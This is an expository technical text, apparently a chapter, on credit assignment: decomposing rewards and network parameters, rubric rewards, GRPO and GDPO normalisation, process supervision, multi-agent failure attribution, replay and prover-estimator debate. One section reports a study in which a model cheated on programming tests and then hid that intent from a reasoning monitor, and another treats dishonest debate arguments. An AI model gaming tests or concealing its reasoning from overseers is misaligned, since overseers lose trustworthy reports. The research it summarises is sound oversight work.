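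With two or three components, the program scored higher than Rainbow, a strong learner at the time, on six Atari games. Other changes in the design could explain this, so it is not direct evidence that the splits were right. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, the split made sense. One component rose mainly when the submarine rescued divers and refilled its oxygen near the surface, and the other when it shot sharks. But when Lin and colleagues ran only the shark policy, the submarine soon ran out of oxygen. The program had separated two sources of reward, but the behaviours that earn them still depend on each other.

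LOMAQ, the method in *Locality Matters*, uses a simpler restriction, that each term may depend only on the state and action of one agent. It fits the sum of these terms to the global reward by least squares while training the agents. *Locality Matters* tests the method on two tasks with 15 agents: balancing poles on carts joined by springs, and covering landmarks with particles that can each move only within a limited region. Agents with learned local rewards reached the same policy as agents with the true ones, after a slight delay.

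The method overestimates the reward when two agents cover the same landmark. The true reward is 1 whether one agent or both are there, but the learned terms add up to 2 when both are. Least squares gives this answer when the agents rarely meet at the landmark, because each term then reflects an agent's value when it is there alone. If the four cases (neither agent there, only the first, only the second, or both) were equally common, the fit for both agents would still be too high, at 1.25.

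Adding a term that depends on both agents corrects the total but again allows the trivial factoring r = r + 0. In the experiment, the joint term came to equal the entire reward, and the individual terms stayed at zero. A small penalty on the joint term prevented this. The individual terms then represented what each agent contributed, and the joint term represented how they interacted.

### Finding parts inside a trained network

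A trained neural network's neurons, attention heads and layers are easy to name, but a single computation may use several of them, and each may take part in several computations. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better units by splitting the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, into components that add up to the original parameters.

As with rewards, adding up is not enough. Consider a small layer that copies two numbers from its input to its output. Its matrix has at least two exact splits:

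| Original | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| (1 0; 0 1) | (1 0; 0 0) + (0 0; 0 1) | (½ ½; ½ ½) + (½ −½; −½ ½) |

Here a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. If usually only one of the two inputs is active, the first split is better, because the network needs just one of its components at a time, while the second split would need both. If the two inputs are usually either equal or opposite, the second split is better, because only one of its components is active at a time, while the first split needs both. The best components therefore depend on the inputs as well as the network.

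*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters into simple components, with as few as possible needed for each input. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, but these estimates are not always accurate. In a check on a toy model, removing random combinations of components that appeared inactive hardly changed the output. The paper left open whether the method would work on networks in practical use.

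The method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with one that removes random combinations of components during training. The new method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately and worked on slightly larger and more complex models.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the next version of the method to a complete but small language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a sixth the size of the smallest Pythia model in the ablation experiments. The paper split each matrix into the simplest kind of piece, the product of one column and one row, like the four pieces in the table above. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, since a network can store more mechanisms than it has neurons.

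Their main change was to how pieces are chosen for ablation. Random removals can miss a rare combination that causes a failure, as in the system that ran out of memory. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage, then train the decomposition to withstand it. This test is much stricter, although the search may still miss the worst case.

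Many of the resulting pieces had recognisable roles. In one attention layer, two pieces together detected "it" followed by a form of a verb such as "is". Pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so an experiment that removes one head at a time may remove parts of several mechanisms at once. The decomposition needed fewer active pieces than transcoders (simpler networks trained to imitate a layer) to reach the same accuracy, and it was less prone to splitting one feature into many narrow ones.

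Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to manually edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected. They call this a proof of concept. They rarely grouped pieces into larger components, so some of the pieces they studied may be fragments of a mechanism.

### Why observation alone is not enough

Parameter decomposition allows experiments on the network, but some programs can only observe data. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that such a program cannot identify independent factors without further assumptions.

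A rotation shows why. Suppose an image depends on two independent variables, s₁ and s₂, each with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

z₁ and z₂ are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and together they contain the same information as s₁ and s₂. A model based on z₁ and z₂ therefore gives every possible image the same probability as one based on s₁ and s₂, so more images cannot show which description is right. If s₁ is the position of a lamp and s₂ its brightness, each *z* is a mixture of the two.

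Other continuous distributions do not help if the relation between the variables and the image can take any form, because one can stretch each variable until it has a normal distribution, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching.

Extra information can distinguish s₁ and s₂ from z₁ and z₂. For example, a program can observe the system under different conditions. If the variance of s₁ rises to 4 while that of s₂ stays at 1, the covariance of z₁ and z₂ becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. They are no longer independent, so a program that requires independence under both conditions can reject them. Labels can also help, as can an assumption that each variable depends on only a few others.

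Another option is to intervene. A button that changes only the lamp's brightness changes s₂ alone but changes both z₁ and z₂. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, used this to learn variables from images. Their method compares what happens after an action *a* with what happens after a₀, which means doing nothing. If the action affects only variable *j*, the ratio of the probabilities of the next image *x′* simplifies to

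P(x′ | x, a) / P(x′ | x, a₀) = P(sⱼ′ | s, a) / P(sⱼ′ | s, a₀).

Everything the action does not affect cancels out, including the distortion from turning the variables into an image. The remainder depends on only one variable in the next state, the one the action controls.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that this identifies the variables, apart from their order and scale. The main conditions are that some action affects each variable in a way that clearly differs from its natural behaviour, that the image determines the state, and that each action's effect shows up in at most one learned variable. They conjecture that training tends to meet the last condition, but do not prove that it will.

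On images from three simple games, the method outperformed the alternatives. In the hardest game, where an agent must find a key and open a door, the learned variables had an average match of 0.57 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Removing the comparison between actions and doing nothing lowered this only to 0.51, a smaller difference than the typical variation between runs, so the evidence that this comparison caused the improvement is weak. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because the door stays in the same place throughout each game, so no action can reveal its position as a separate variable.

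Some variables also move together. In the taxi game, a passenger moves only when riding in the taxi, so their positions are not fully independent, and a perfect score may be impossible.

The limit does not affect a designer who can already change each part separately, as in the four-score test or differential grouping. That designer knows which part changed and only needs to learn how the score responds.

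### Predicting combinations the program has not seen

A learned split may match all its training data and still be wrong about how the parts combine. To check it, a designer can fit the split on some changes and use it to predict others:

1. Before fitting, set aside some combinations of changes. Include cases where several parts change at once.
2. Fit the split on the original system, the single changes and any remaining combinations, then stop adjusting it.
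3. For each combination set aside, predict the new score by adding the change in each affected part's own term to the original score.
4. Run these combinations and compare the errors with both the noise in the scores and the largest error the designer can accept.
5. Repeat the comparison with random splits that have the same number and sizes of groups. If these predict equally well, the learned split has added nothing.

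Step 3 matters because a wrong split can still predict the total well. If *r* predicts new cases well, so does r/2 + r/2. But suppose each half is assigned to one part, and changing the first part raises the score from 10 to 14. The first part's term rises from 5 to 7 while the second part's term is held at 5, so the split predicts 12 instead of 14 and fails the test.

Suppose a system scores 10, and new versions of parts A, B and C add 4, 3 and 2 points when tried one at a time. An additive split predicts the scores of the four combinations set aside, those with two or more new versions, by adding the corresponding gains to 10.

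| New parts | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 | 17 |
| A and C | 16 | 16 |
| B and C | 15 | 18 |
| A, B and C | 19 | 22 |

The errors suggest an interaction of 3 between B and C. If the designer puts B and C in one group worth 8 points, the split gives 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 for all three, which is correct. But the designer chose this group after seeing the result, so the match doesn't test the grouping. A fair test would need other versions of the parts or new inputs.

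The combinations set aside for testing should include some that the training data lack. In the landmark task, a test that placed both agents on the landmark would expose the error, because the predicted reward is 2 and the true reward is 1. The same applies to learning parents. If a machine's two neighbours share a power supply and always fail together, the data cannot show which of them affects the machine. Finding out requires a test that shuts down one neighbour and leaves the other running.

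Testing random combinations is a good way to measure how often a split fails. If 300 of them produce no serious error, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all combinations would produce one. The designer should still test the combination chosen using the split, and search for the largest error, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. If the program used such a search in training, the final check needs new inputs and a different search, because the program may have learned to avoid only the errors that the first search could find.

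## Factoring the assessment of language models and agents

A language model can write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before anyone checks its answer. An agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, may take a hundred steps to produce a result, and several agents may share the work. Often the only feedback is a single pass or fail.

Suppose three agents plan a trip together and book a hotel for the wrong month. A designer can split the verdict in three ways:

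- By criterion: the price and the location were right, but the dates were wrong.
- By step: the error came at step 12, when an agent read 4/5 as 5 April instead of 4 May.
- By agent: the agent that searched for hotels made the error.

An assessor can know that the dates were wrong without knowing that the error occurred at step 12. Each split needs its own tests of whether its pieces combine as the designer assumes and whether improving one piece improves the whole.

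### Rubrics as rewards

A program can check the answer to a maths problem but not the quality of medical advice. For such tasks, developers use rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model, the judge, checks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a reference answer in view. One version of the reward was

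r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ was 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

This standard is additive over the criteria, so it can give the same score to answers of very different quality. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has two essential criteria and one of each other kind, for a total weight of 3.9. An answer that omits only the essential advice to call an ambulance scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. An answer that omits only the important and optional points also scores 0.74. Most doctors would consider the first answer much worse, because the rest of the advice is worth little to someone who does not call an ambulance.

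In another version, the judge read the same rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This version produced the best results overall. The single mark may have reflected how the criteria interact, but Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights in the sum by hand, so poor weights could also explain the difference.

Rubrics still helped. The following scores are for 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. All three rubric versions used the overall mark.

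| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric added about 8 points even without a reference answer. Some of this gain may come from the knowledge of the model that wrote the rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

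In the main experiments, the same model served as judge in training and testing, so the trained models may have partly learned that judge's preferences. But scores also rose on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% relative to training on marks without a rubric. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so the judge's preferences about writing can hardly explain that gain.

### Normalising before or after adding

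Gunjal and colleagues trained their model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

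When there are several criteria, the result depends on whether the program adds the scores before or after this step. Suppose each of four answers can earn one point for being correct and one for being short enough.

| Correct, short | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Correct, normalised | Short, normalised | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −1 | −0.42 |
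| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −1 | −0.42 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.58 | −1.73 | 1 | −0.73 |

Normalising the sum gives the last three answers the same advantage, although one is wrong and the other two are too long. Normalising each score before adding distinguishes them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes this second method, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they do not grow with the number of criteria. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, adding first discards all differences between answers with the same total.

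Whether those differences should count depends on the global standard. If the designer wants the highest sum, the last three answers are equally good. GDPO still ranks the correct ones higher here because it divides each score by its spread, which gives more weight to criteria on which answers rarely differ.

This can also work against correctness. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are short enough and 8 are correct, including the one that is too long. The long, correct answer gets −3.87 for length and +1 for correctness, a total of −2.87. A short, wrong answer gets 0.26 − 1 = −0.74. Training then discourages the correct answer more strongly than the wrong one, although the raw rewards for each answer add up to 1.

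Normalising each criterion's scores before adding them can also erase differences between answers. Liu and colleagues mention three answers with scores of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each answer's two normalised scores cancel when added, so GDPO gives all three answers an advantage of zero, as GRPO does.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in experiments. Over five training runs of a small model that had to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, GRPO was slightly ahead in a few comparisons.

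The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a maths competition, show how the two criteria compete.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards for correctness and length, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate than before training. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues then tried rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. An answer then scores 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is correct but long, and 2 if it is correct and short, so the criteria have an interaction of 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. This interaction directly encodes the designer's priority, and with GDPO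 the new reward raised accuracy above that of the untrained model.

Safety raises a similar problem. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that under GDPO, an agent that scores 8 for reaching its goal but violates a safety rule could get a higher advantage than a safe agent that scores 5. If no amount of success makes up for a violation, the standard needs a condition of this kind too. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that GDPO still adds the criteria together before the model learns from them, so conflicting criteria can interfere with each other.

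Neither GRPO nor GDPO locates errors within an answer, because both give every token in an answer the same advantage, as *MemCalib* (2026) explains. If an answer is penalized for one false sentence, training discourages its true sentences just as much, like the critic that weakened the tendency behind every move in a lost chess game.

### Supervising the steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines a compromise in which the learner gets a label every *k* steps.

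When a model can recover from mistakes, grading its steps can reveal a mistake in far fewer runs than grading only its results. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of runs when it gets a certain step right and in 45% when it gets that step wrong. An assessment based only on results needs about 800 runs of each kind for this 5-point difference to reach twice its standard error. A grader who can recognise the mistake needs to see it only once, but must read every step of every run.

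In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers. To get the reasoning right as well, the model needed feedback on its steps, or a reward model (a program that predicts grades) that imitated such feedback.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used harder problems and compared reward models trained on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. A large reward model replaced human graders. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every amount of data. Part of its advantage over checking final answers came from solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, which count as correct when only the answer is checked. When the large reward model judged whole solutions instead, outcome supervision improved but still did worse.

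Step labels can also come from a rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalise unsound reasoning steps even if the final answer is right.

### Comparing runs that pass through the same state

Labelling every click and search an agent makes is rarely practical. GiGPO, which Lang Feng and colleagues published in 2025, instead scores each step by finding states that occur in several runs of the same task and comparing the rewards that followed each visit.

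Suppose an agent reaches the same kitchen empty-handed in three runs of a household task. In the first run, it opens the right cupboard and finishes four steps later. In the second, it goes to the bathroom first and finishes after twelve steps, and in the third it never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 0.95⁴ = 0.81, 0.95¹² = 0.54 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.45, gives the three choices scores of +0.36, +0.09 and −0.45. GiGPO adds each choice's score to the advantage of the whole run.

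Feng and colleagues reported success rates more than 12 percentage points above GRPO's on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and more than 9 points above on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The method needs no additional runs, but it has several limits:

- A state that only one run visits has nothing to compare with, so the choice made there gets no score of its own. *BLPO* (2026) measures the share of decisions that do get a nonzero score and calls it coverage.
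- Two runs may reach the same kitchen with different histories. If only one agent has already searched the fridge, opening it is a sensible choice for the other agent alone. According to *AdaStep* (2026), a later method called HGPO takes this history into account when it groups states.
- The later actions differ as well. As in LEX, a good choice followed by a blunder gets a low score.

Irreversible mistakes also make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. *GraphHCA* (2026) tests step credit on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and gets no signal until the end. If the agent pushes a box into a corner at move 5, the level may become unsolvable. If it does, every later choice leads to the same failure, so comparing those choices can't identify the mistake. To find it, the program needs runs that reached the same position before move 5 and then made a different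 move.

Published gains from methods like these are hard to compare. *AdaStep* allows 30 steps per task on WebShop, while *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows 15. The second paper trains only one model of each size and evaluates each selected version three times on ALFWorld, so its reported spread excludes variation between training runs.

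Scoring each step reliably can still lead to blaming the wrong step if earlier steps damaged the system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a correct copy of the remaining code, but only 36.5% when they continued from code they had already changed. A critic that judged each repair by its own tests would attribute damage from earlier repairs to later ones.

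### Finding the agent responsible

When a team of agents fails, its developers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, which tests whether language models can identify that agent. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams. For most of these teams, a program chose the agents for the task. The remaining logs came from one hand-built system.

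Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read the entire log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, with an average accuracy of 14.2%. Random guessing would find the right step about 12% of the time.

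Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the table, all the models read one step at a time, and the GPT-4o figures are averages of its results with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built system: agent | Hand-built system: step |
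|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Judging by the percentages, the newer results appear to come from only 63 logs of generated teams and 28 of the hand-built system. One log would therefore change the hand-built system's figures by 3.6 points, but the improvement is far larger than that. Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent, especially in the hand-built system, whose logs average 29 steps, compared with 9 for the generated teams.

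Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of smaller models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the logs from generated teams, while the best method of asking the model directly found it in 14%. They conclude that models encode more about the failure than their answers show. But the classifier learned from labelled logs, so it may also have learned where in a log the faulty step tends to be. *StepFinder* (2026), a small trained model that outperforms language-model judges, is built to favour early steps. Other trained models also do well, such as *ASCon* (2026), which averages 82% by agent and 64% by step on its own main benchmark.

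Fuller records also make errors easier to locate. The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with full traces. A program that could search these traces named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. As with Meta-DENDRAL's annotated spectra, locating an error depends on a record of what produced it. Letting the program re-run parts of the system raised its step accuracy from 30% to only 33%.

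### Three answers for one failure

Accuracy on these benchmarks depends on which step counts as responsible, and the definitions differ. Suppose a researcher agent copies a wrong date at step 3, and a checker agent approves the date at step 5. At step 8, a writer agent makes an unrelated arithmetic error. Either error alone would make the final answer wrong.

Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would lead to success, assuming that all later actions would then be correct too. That mistake is step 3, because the assumption removes the mistake at step 8. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the point at which it becomes inevitable, given each agent's role. They would choose step 5, because the system could still recover from the wrong date until the checker approved it.

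A third approach is to correct one step and let the same agents continue. Correcting step 3 or 5 may not prevent the writer's mistake at step 8, and correcting step 8 leaves the date wrong. If the writer always makes this mistake, no single correction works, as in the earlier case of two faults.

These definitions are all valid, but they suit different purposes. A developer who wants fewer wrong dates should look at the researcher, while one who wants a dependable check should look at the checker. Getting a working result requires two repairs, and labeling a single step hides this from the developer.

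### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the third approach to score diagnoses without labels. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated online shop. After a failed run, another model chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the state before that step, takes the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is

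causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after repeating the old action.

The second term is a placebo, which keeps the diagnosis from getting credit for failures that the agent avoids simply by trying again. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the new action and in one of five after repeating the old one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points.

On 62 failures with an average of 66 steps, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points. But none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain. Some of the five failures that no model repaired may need two corrections, or the models may have missed the single correction that would work.

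Replay also exposes a shortcut in label-based benchmarks. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Replay can identify a step where an error could be repaired rather than the step that caused it. An agent that copied a wrong figure at step 3 might still succeed if it looked the figure up again at step 40, and replay would credit a correction at either step. This is useful for rescuing the run but less useful for preventing the mistake.

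Replay works only if the program restores everything that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and continued from it with a fixed script instead of a language model. In 24 test states, the restored runs always agreed with one another, so comparing them only with one another would have missed the error. They differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that as well, all the restored runs matched the original.

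In that experiment the differences never changed the final result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would affect a language model. They recommend that anyone who uses replay to find the cause of a failure first report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run. For agents that behave randomly, it is enough for unchanged replays and original runs to have similar distributions of results.

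Another option is to create failures with a known cause. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labelled failures, each made by replaying a run up to some step and inserting one error. The label is certain if the replay is exact, but a test made of single errors contains few of the combined failures that make real runs hard to diagnose.

Agents also interact because a model's response to a claim can depend on where the claim appears to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models saw a wrong claim, with the same wording, either as part of their own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a message. Moving a step from one agent to another can therefore change the result even if the text of that step stays the same.

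To train agents rather than diagnose them, a program can measure the effect of each message in its context. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which keeps the history before a message fixed, samples alternative messages from the same agent, and compares the results, much like a difference utility. The survey also describes Causal Agent Replay, which uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the paper on that method, tests it only on artificial cases with known answers.

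### When the steps only look good

Process supervision rewards a model for steps that a grader approves of, so the model can learn to write such steps without reasoning any better. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, in which case grading the text improves the writing rather than the computation.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the first model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Some developers therefore keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training, so that people can still use it to look for misbehaviour.

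Hiding the reasoning removes direct feedback on its steps, but other methods can partly replace that feedback. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, scores a step in a maths solution by how often continuations from that point reach the right answer. The score doesn't depend on how the step reads, so a persuasive but useless step gains nothing. However, a wrong step still scores 0.7 if the model recovers from it 70% of the time. The method also still changes how the model reasons.

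With agents, a grader can often ignore the explanation and check what an action did. *ReplayRCA* discards free-text fields, such as the stated reason for a refund, before it carries out a proposed action. The diagnosing model therefore can't use those fields to raise its score with a good explanation or to pass instructions to the agent.

### Arguments with no visible fault

A more basic objection is that an argument can be wrong even when no judge can find the faulty step. The problem came up in work on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person with limited time decides between them. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described such arguments, which they called obfuscated arguments, after encountering them in experiments with human debaters.

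Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Each step then has a 99% chance of being right, so a judge who examines one step has good reason to accept it. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but cannot point to the error. The judge may be unable to distinguish this argument from an honest one with 100 correct steps.

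The split into steps is exact here, because the argument is sound only if every step is. But there is no standard for judging each step that anyone can apply. Grading in more detail does not help if the graders cannot recognise the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the task so that nobody has to find the faulty step. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. If the prover disputes an estimate, the debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way.

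In the example, the estimator could give each step a probability of 99%. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A dishonest prover who does not know where the error is will struggle to show that any particular estimate is too low. The estimator can therefore resist the argument without finding the error.

The same tactic could defeat an honest prover, because 100 correct steps, each estimated at 99%, also give the conclusion a probability of 37%. The solution depends on a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the probability of the main claim. The chain of 100 steps fails this condition, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% reduces the conclusion's from 100% to 37%.

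An honest prover must therefore look for an argument with some redundancy. Suppose a claim holds if at least 60 of 100 independent checks succeed. Even if the estimator gives each check only a 90% chance, the claim remains almost certain. In the paper's own example, a programmer wants to show that some code is correct. The tests must cover the code well enough to be convincing together, even if the estimator doubts each one.

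The paper proves two guarantees for problems that can be broken down repeatedly in this way. An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can always win. An honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. The first guarantee does not cover a true claim whose only known proof is a long chain of essential steps, so an honest prover may lose the debate over such a claim even if every step is correct.

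## What to do when no factoring holds

Some systems have no pieces that a critic can judge separately. Dietterich and Buchanan claimed that asking when a standard can be factored is equivalent to asking which structures a program can learn. Taken literally, this would mean a program cannot learn a system that does not factor. But they also suggested a fallback in which the program stops dividing the credit and learns larger units.

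### Learning larger units

One example is STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s that generated sequences of actions for a robot called Shakey. STRIPS could save a successful sequence in a general form and later use it as a single operator. If the sequence reached its goal, the program did not have to determine how much each action had contributed.

The price is a much larger set of things to learn. With ten operators and six steps, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences. If the score splits into terms for shorter units, a program can test the options for each unit separately:

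| Units | Options per unit | Total to test |
|---|---|---|
| Six single steps | 10 | 60 |
| Three pairs | 100 | 300 |
| Two triples | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| One sequence of six | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

It therefore makes sense to merge only the steps that interact. If the first two steps interact and the other four do not, the program has 100 + 40 = 140 options to test.

STRIPS had a description of what each operator did and could plan with it, so it did not have to try a million sequences. A program without such a description has to find good sequences by trial. Saving sequences also adds work, because each one is another option to consider at every later step. STRIPS recorded which actions set up the conditions for later ones, so it could reuse part of a saved plan and needed fewer new sequences.

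Researchers working on classifier systems, which learn collections of simple rules, faced the same choice. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes how John Holland's original systems rewarded the rule that produced a good output, and that rule passed some of the reward back to the rule that had activated it. Some rules gained reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. "Pittsburgh-style" systems avoided this problem by evolving whole sets of rules and scoring each set as a unit.

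### A standard with no partial credit

In parity learning, the larger units can be too numerous to test. Suppose each input consists of 50 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of ten particular bits are on. The learner sees inputs with their labels and must find the ten bits, but there are 10,272,278,170 possible sets of ten.

A learner that has found nine of the ten bits and predicts the label from their parity is wrong whenever the missing bit is on. That happens half the time, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. Every other wrong set of bits gives the same accuracy. Its prediction is wrong whenever an odd number of the bits that are in either that set or the correct one, but not both, are on, and this happens for half of all inputs. The learner therefore can't use accuracy to tell whether one wrong set is closer than another to the right ten bits.

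The problem of two programs having to agree on a meeting day is the smallest case of parity, with two bits. With ten bits, every bit has a first-order Sobol index of zero and each hidden bit has a total index of 100%, because all the variance comes from the interaction among all ten.

A learner that can choose its inputs can still find the bits easily. It needs one baseline run and 50 more that each flip a different bit, and the label changes for exactly the ten hidden bits. The problem is hard only for a learner limited to random examples.

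### What averages cannot reveal

Many learning methods use examples only to calculate averages, such as how often a certain bit equals the label. The statistical query model describes such methods. As *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines it, the learner chooses a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution of examples, with an error of at most τ, but never sees an individual example.

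Suppose a problem has *d* possible answers that are uncorrelated with one another. According to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a learner with tolerance τ then needs at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to do better than chance by a margin of about τ. The reason is that the squares of a query's correlations with uncorrelated functions add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above τ with no more than 1/τ² of them. If the right answer is not among these, the learner may get a reply that would be equally acceptable for all the others. Each query therefore rules out only about 1/τ² candidates.

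For the ten hidden bits and a tolerance of 0.01, one query rules out about 10,000 candidates, and the formula gives a minimum of about 514,000 queries. A tolerance of 0.001 reduces the minimum to about 5,100, but estimating an average that precisely takes about a hundred times as many examples. Either way, the number of queries times the number of examples per query is about five billion, so this approach is hardly better than checking the candidates one by one.

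Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, has a similar problem. It changes the network's weights in a direction given by a gradient, which in its basic form is an average over examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use an earlier result that limits how much this average can depend on the hidden bits. If the network's own gradients are at most 1 in size, the variance of the training gradient across the possible sets is at most one divided by the number of sets. With 10.3 billion sets, the part of the gradient that depends on the answer is typically no larger than 0.00001, and errors of that size can hide it.

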